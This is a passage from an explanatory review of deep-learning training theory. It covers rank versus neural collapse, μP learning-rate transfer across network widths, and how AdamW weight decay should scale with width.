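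Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori attribute the success of merging to low rank, and in their experiments the rank was low by the time merging worked. But for networks with one hidden layer, their proof relies only on the starting weights disappearing and the inputs being nearly perpendicular. Two high-rank weight matrices could be merged just as well if they responded to separate sets of directions. The 2025 version also includes a theorem for deep ReLU networks under additional assumptions, but the abstract of the 2026 conference version lists only deep linear networks and ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

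Low rank doesn't always accompany a good fit, either. In networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons, stronger weight decay lowered the rank even when the network misclassified many of its training examples. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also found low rank in published language models with up to about six billion parameters. They did not train versions of these models with different weight decay, so the measurements cannot show what caused the low rank.

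### What the studies mean by rank

The studies measure rank in different ways, and a collapsed solution would count as low rank under some of the measures. The table shows what each paper reports and the value for a collapsed solution with ten classes.

| Study | Quantity measured | Value at collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Súkeník and colleagues | Rank of the class means in a layer of the head | 10 |
| Garrod and Keating | Number of singular values above 10^(−6) | 9 |
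| Garrod and colleagues | Effective rank of the average scores per class | 9 |
| Galanti and colleagues | Number of singular values above 0.001 times the largest, averaged over the network's weight matrices | depends on the earlier layers |
| Chen and colleagues | Distance of the hidden weights from a matrix of rank one or two | no equivalent, since the network has one output |
| Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori | Square root of the sum of squared singular values, divided by the largest one | 3 for a matrix with nine equal singular values |

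The distinction matters most for the conflicting results on generalisation. Layers in ResNet-18 have up to 512 output channels, so their weight matrices can have ranks in the hundreds. Galanti and colleagues would count a fall in rank from 400 to 200 as a strong low-rank effect, but it would still leave enough room for all ten classes to stay as far apart as in the collapsed solution. In the 45 MNIST models, a fall in effective rank from 9 to 5 means that the class scores themselves use fewer dimensions, which limits how far apart the classes can be.

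Both findings could therefore be correct. Removing directions that carry no information about the classes may help slightly, or at least do no harm, but reducing the rank below that of the collapsed solution may shrink the margin and hurt accuracy. Zangrando and colleagues proved a limit of K for the rank of weight matrices, which is in the harmless range. None of the studies linking low rank to better generalisation shows that the low-rank solutions of the deep features model generalise better than collapse.

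### More classes and skip connections

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small, and their ten classes are close to the minimum at which the theory predicts a clear advantage for low rank. A dataset such as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, would be a stronger test. It would also change what counts as a wide network. A head with 200 neurons has 20 per class on CIFAR-10, while ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, has 2,048 features, or about two per class. If the tendency to collapse depends on this ratio, the ImageNet equivalent of the 200-neuron head would have 20,000 neurons.

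The architecture may matter even more. Garrod and colleagues point out that most of the networks in which Papyan and colleagues first observed neural collapse had residual connections. The VGG models in that study, which lack these connections and most resemble the plain head, stayed furthest from collapse. Garrod and colleagues suggest that residual connections may be an important reason why collapse is so common. This would fit the proof that collapse is nearly optimal in very deep residual networks with suitable weight decay.

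In the experiments on images, the backbone has skip connections but the head does not. A standard ResNet has only one fully connected layer after the backbone, and with that design Garrod and colleagues found the effective rank of collapse. The low-rank solutions appeared when they and the other experimenters added several plain layers. Training the same head with and without skip connections, at several widths and with the penalty on features and head, would show whether the low-rank solutions depend on this unusual design.

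## Width, learning rate and weight decay in practical training

A wide network can also end training at a higher loss because its settings suit a narrower one. The loss is most sensitive to the learning rate, whose best value often depends on the width.

### The best learning rate changes with width

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 at widths from 256 to 8,192. They first used the standard parametrisation, the default in common deep-learning software. It shrinks a layer's random starting weights as its number of inputs grows and uses the same learning rate for every layer and width. The learning rate with the lowest training error fell by roughly a factor of ten from the narrowest network to the widest. At the narrowest network's best learning rate, the widest did very badly or diverged, so comparing widths at that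 rate would have made width look harmful.

A small linear network shows the cause. It multiplies a single input by n hidden weights u and combines the results with output weights v, so for an input of 1 the output is v·u. Under the standard parametrisation, the entries of u start at about 1 and those of v at about 1/√n. A training step with learning rate η adds ηθv to u and ηθu to v, where θ depends on the current error. The new output is

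v·u + ηθ·(u·u + v·v) + η²θ²·(v·u)

Here u·u is about n and v·v is about 1. With ηθ = 0.01, one step changes the output by about 2.6 at width 256 and about 82 at width 8,192.

Dividing the learning rate by n stops the output from blowing up, but the input weights then contribute almost nothing to the change, because their term, ηθ·(v·v), shrinks like 1/n. Yang and colleagues note that this choice leads to the lazy regime at infinite width. They proposed scaling layers differently, a scheme known as maximal update parametrisation, or μP. In the example, μP starts the entries of v at about 1/n, multiplies the learning rate of u by n and divides that of v by n. Each layer then changes the output by about ηθ at every width.

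Under μP, the best learning rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192, and at any fixed learning rate a wider network did at least as well as a narrower one. Yang and colleagues also compared training error throughout training, repeating each run from five random starts. Under the standard parametrisation with a small learning rate, training error fell with width only until a width of 2,048, and with a large learning rate wider networks did worse. Under μP, wider networks had lower training error at every stage. The same pattern held almost throughout training for a four-layer language model at widths from 256 to 32,768, with one run per width.

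A language model of width 8,192 had a higher training error under the standard parametrisation than under μP, even with the best single learning rate. In larger tests, Yang and colleagues tuned a small model under μP and copied its settings to a large one. For BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, this lowered the test loss from 1.731 with the published settings to 1.683. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, the validation loss was 1.98 instead of 2.03, although the two runs also differed in their attention mechanism and numerical precision.

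Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, traced most of this benefit to the embedding layer, a table that assigns a vector to each word fragment. They trained GPT-style models of widths 128 to 2,048, the largest with about a billion parameters, and tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and a standard parametrisation whose learning rate shrinks with width. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate was enough to match μP. When this layer learned too slowly, training became unstable.

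The deep features model avoids the blow-up with width if all its starting values, including the free features, follow the 1/√d rule.

### Weight decay under AdamW

Most of the studies of large models use the optimiser AdamW, which treats weight decay differently from gradient descent. Its predecessor Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It moves the weight by η·m/√v, which is of order η whether the gradients are large or small. If one adds the penalty to the training error, its gradient λw is divided by √v too. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, weights with large gradients then decay less than others. AdamW instead shrinks all weights at the same rate:

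w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

At a minimum of the regularised loss R, the gradient of the fit term cancels λw. AdamW instead converges where the rescaled gradient m/√v cancels λw, which is generally a different point. AdamW therefore does not minimise R, and a network trained with it can miss the global minimum of R even if training works perfectly.

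Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, showed that the update makes the weights a moving average of past updates. The influence of an update falls by a factor of e every

τ = 1/(ηλ)

steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, τ is 10,000 steps. An update from 10,000 steps ago still has 37 per cent of the influence of the latest one, and an update from 30,000 steps ago has 5 per cent. On a dataset of 320,000 images with batches of 100, this is an average over roughly three passes through the data.

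### Layers followed by normalisation

Many networks normalise a layer's output by rescaling it to a fixed size. Halving the layer's weights then leaves the function unchanged but cuts their weight decay penalty to a quarter. Because the weights can be halved indefinitely, the regularised loss has no minimum at nonzero weights in that layer, and the penalty no longer favours some of the layer's functions over others.

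Weight decay still affects training because it shrinks the weights, and smaller weights change direction faster. An Adam update has about the same length whatever the size of the weights, so halving the weights doubles the angle by which a step turns them. Under plain gradient descent, the angle quadruples because the gradient also doubles. The rate at which the weights change direction is called the effective learning rate.

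Weight decay does not shrink the weights to zero, because each update also adds to their length. If successive updates point in unrelated directions, a step of AdamW adds about η² to the mean square of the weights, and weight decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of that mean square. These effects balance when it equals η/(2λ). For η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the typical weight is about 0.07, and each step changes the weights by about 1.4 per cent. In general, the weights settle at a size proportional to √(η/λ), and the relative change per step is proportional to √(ηλ) (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025, *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*).

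A theorem by Wang and Aitchison shows that λ is hard to interpret on its own in these networks. If normalisation makes the output independent of the overall scale of the weights, then multiplying λ and ε by ten and dividing the learning rate and starting weights by ten leaves the outputs at every step unchanged. The weights are ten times smaller throughout, so the penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², is a tenth of the original even though λ is ten times larger. Two networks can therefore compute the same function throughout training but have different regularised losses.

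### Why weight decay helps

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay helps by changing the course of training and is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers with small and large learning rates, then lowered the rate to 0.001 in every run. Runs with the same λ ended with the same cross-entropy and total weight, and therefore the same regularised loss, but those that started with a large learning rate made fewer mistakes on new images.

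D'Angelo and colleagues' explanation involves the noise in stochastic gradient descent. Without weight decay, the scores keep growing, the cross-entropy approaches zero and the noise disappears. Weight decay limits the scores, so the noise persists. They conjecture that this noise acts like an extra penalty on how sensitively the output depends on the weights. They did not prove the conjecture, but their results support it. The sensitivity fell as η × λ increased, and test error on Tiny-ImageNet was lowest when the product was about 0.005.

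Language models are usually trained on each piece of text only about once, so they have little opportunity to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 50,000 steps and found a lower final training error with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 than with no weight decay. They then trained a model without weight decay, adjusting its learning rate at each step to match the effective learning rate of the runs with weight decay, and its training error followed the same curve as theirs. This worked in 32-bit arithmetic, but in the less precise bfloat16 format the model without weight decay diverged.

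Other experiments did not find this benefit. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026), a vision transformer and a GPT model both ended at a higher training error with weight decay than without it. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) reports no significant benefit from weight decay in runs of 2,000 steps. The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. D'Angelo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the advantage appears only after about 80 per cent of training. Also, weight decay with a timescale of 10,000 steps would have little effect in a run of 2,000.

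Weight decay may still have a regularising effect in the deep features model, where the penalty determines which solution is best. That model has no normalisation layers, and its experiments use ordinary gradient descent on the full training set, so there is no batch noise for weight decay to sustain.

### How weight decay should change with width

For hidden layers under AdamW, μP makes the learning rate proportional to 1/width, so if λ stays fixed, τ grows in proportion to the width. In a network 16 times as wide, the timescale in the earlier example rises from 10,000 to 160,000 steps. After 50,000 steps at a constant learning rate, less than 1 per cent of the random starting weights would remain in the narrow network, compared with 73 per cent in the wide one. The two networks would then differ partly because weight decay had removed much less of the wide network's starting weights.

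Wang and Aitchison therefore proposed making λ proportional to the width, which keeps τ constant. They tested the rule on ResNet-18 at half, normal and double width, using 320,000 small ImageNet images, and on eight-layer GPT models with widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. The best value of λ rose with width, but the best setting was much more stable when they expressed λ relative to width. When they kept λ fixed, the learning rate that worked best for ResNet-18 on new images again depended on the width, which removed the main advantage of μP. *GQA-μP* (2026) derives the same proportional rule. If λ grows faster than the width, decay eventually overwhelms learning, and if it grows more slowly, the effect of decay vanishes.

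Kosson and colleagues investigated why the rule works in LLaMA language models. They trained models with widths of up to 2,048, or about a billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens (word fragments). μP is based on the assumption that an update of a given relative size changes a layer's output more in a wider network, because updates line up with the inputs better than random weights do. Kosson and colleagues found that this holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, an update of the same relative size changed the output by about the same amount at every width.

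Under μP with a fixed λ, a network 16 times as wide has relative updates four times smaller once the weights have settled, so its features change too slowly. Making λ proportional to the width removes this difference late in training but keeps the early updates small. μP then works mainly as an extra warm-up, a period of small steps at the start. Kosson and colleagues could largely reproduce its benefit by replacing the μP scaling with an exponential warm-up, although training was less stable at high learning rates. The usual linear warm-up was not enough, even when it lasted for half of training.

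*Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule in which λ grows more slowly with width, chosen so that each layer amplifies its input by the same factor at every width. In LLaMA-style models with widths from 256 to 2,048 (19 to 500 million parameters), this required λ for weight matrices to grow like the square root of the width, with no decay on embeddings and normalisation parameters. A 16-fold increase in width therefore makes λ 4 times as large instead of 16. With this rule, the best learning rate and λ at a width of 256 carried over to the wider models.

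Fan and colleagues also measured the singular values of the trained matrices. Doubling λ shrank them all by a factor of about √2 but hardly changed their relative sizes, and so hardly changed the effective rank. In the deep features model, however, stronger weight decay lowers the rank. This difference suggests that the link between weight decay and rank depends on the optimiser and architecture, at least over the range of λ Fan and colleagues tested.

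The correct rule also depends on how long training lasts. Kalra and Barkeshli kept η × λ constant across widths. In runs of 10,000 steps, stronger weight decay raised the training loss extrapolated to infinite width. This extra loss mostly disappeared when they gave larger models proportionally more data, but a slightly wrong learning rate then did more harm at large widths. They did not determine the right scaling for this case, and they ran each setting only once.

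Like AdamW, the newer optimiser Muon multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so decay weakens as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that correcting for this let a model of width 1,024 reach the same validation loss 30 per cent faster.

### A lower training error with a higher regularised loss

These studies report training or validation error without the weight decay penalty, usually before training has converged. They find that well-tuned wider networks do better, which does not contradict Súkeník and colleagues' claim about the regularised loss.

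One solution can have a lower fit term than another but a higher regularised loss, because the regularised loss includes the weight penalty. In the linear features model with cross-entropy, ten classes, two weight layers, one example per class and λ = 2^(−10), the best paired solution has a fit term of 0.0039 and a regularised loss of 0.049. A collapsed network whose correct scores lead by 8, about 5 per cent more than is optimal for it, has a fit term of 0.0030 and a regularised loss of 0.056. These numbers come from the formulas for the two solutions.

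Language models also differ from the deep features model in capacity. In the deep features model, increasing the width beyond K does not reduce the lowest achievable regularised loss. A language model is usually too small to capture everything in its training text, so widening it allows a better fit. That improvement could easily hide a tendency of wide networks to end at solutions with unnecessarily large weights.

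### Separating poor tuning from a costlier solution

Width alone does not make the simplified model's settings wrong, as the following construction shows. We can widen a narrow network at its random starting weights and features by replacing each neuron with k identical copies, dividing each free feature and each weight into the output layer by √k, and dividing each weight between hidden neurons by k. The wide network starts with the same output and penalty, and symmetry keeps the copies identical. With the same learning rate and λ, gradient descent then repeats the narrow network's run step by step, apart from rounding errors, and ends at the same regularised loss. *μpscaling small models* (2026) proves a general version for other optimisers, in which each layer's learning rate and weight decay may need rescaling.

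If the narrow run ends at a low-rank solution, so does its wide copy. So if an ordinary wide network with the same settings ends at collapse instead, the cause must be its different starting weights. One could test this by adding increasing amounts of independent noise to the copied weights until they resemble an ordinary random start, and recording how much noise it takes for training to end at collapse.

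This does not show that the settings are best for wide networks with ordinary initialisation. Súkeník and colleagues found that a higher learning rate favours low rank, so a wide network might need a higher rate to avoid collapse. A fair comparison would try several learning rates and initialisation scales at each width, with many random starts for each combination. It would use ordinary gradient descent without normalisation, because AdamW has different stationary points.

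In this experiment, λ must stay fixed as width increases, because changing it would change the regularised loss and its global minimum. The rules for increasing λ with width are meant to produce good training and good predictions, which is a different purpose. The experimenter should also choose the learning rate that gives the lowest final regularised loss, rather than the best accuracy on new data, because the two goals can conflict. Kosson and colleagues found that as image classifiers got wider, smaller relative changes gave the lowest training error and larger ones gave the lowest validation error.

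Each run should continue until the gradient of the regularised loss is close to zero. If poor tuning causes the higher loss, the loss gap between widths should close at some learning rate or with longer training. If wide networks tend to converge to the higher-loss solution, the gap should remain at every setting, and many runs should end at the regularised loss of the collapsed solution. The deep features model is small enough for thousands of runs because, with four weight layers, ten classes and 50 examples per class, it has about 420,000 trainable parameters even at a width of 300.
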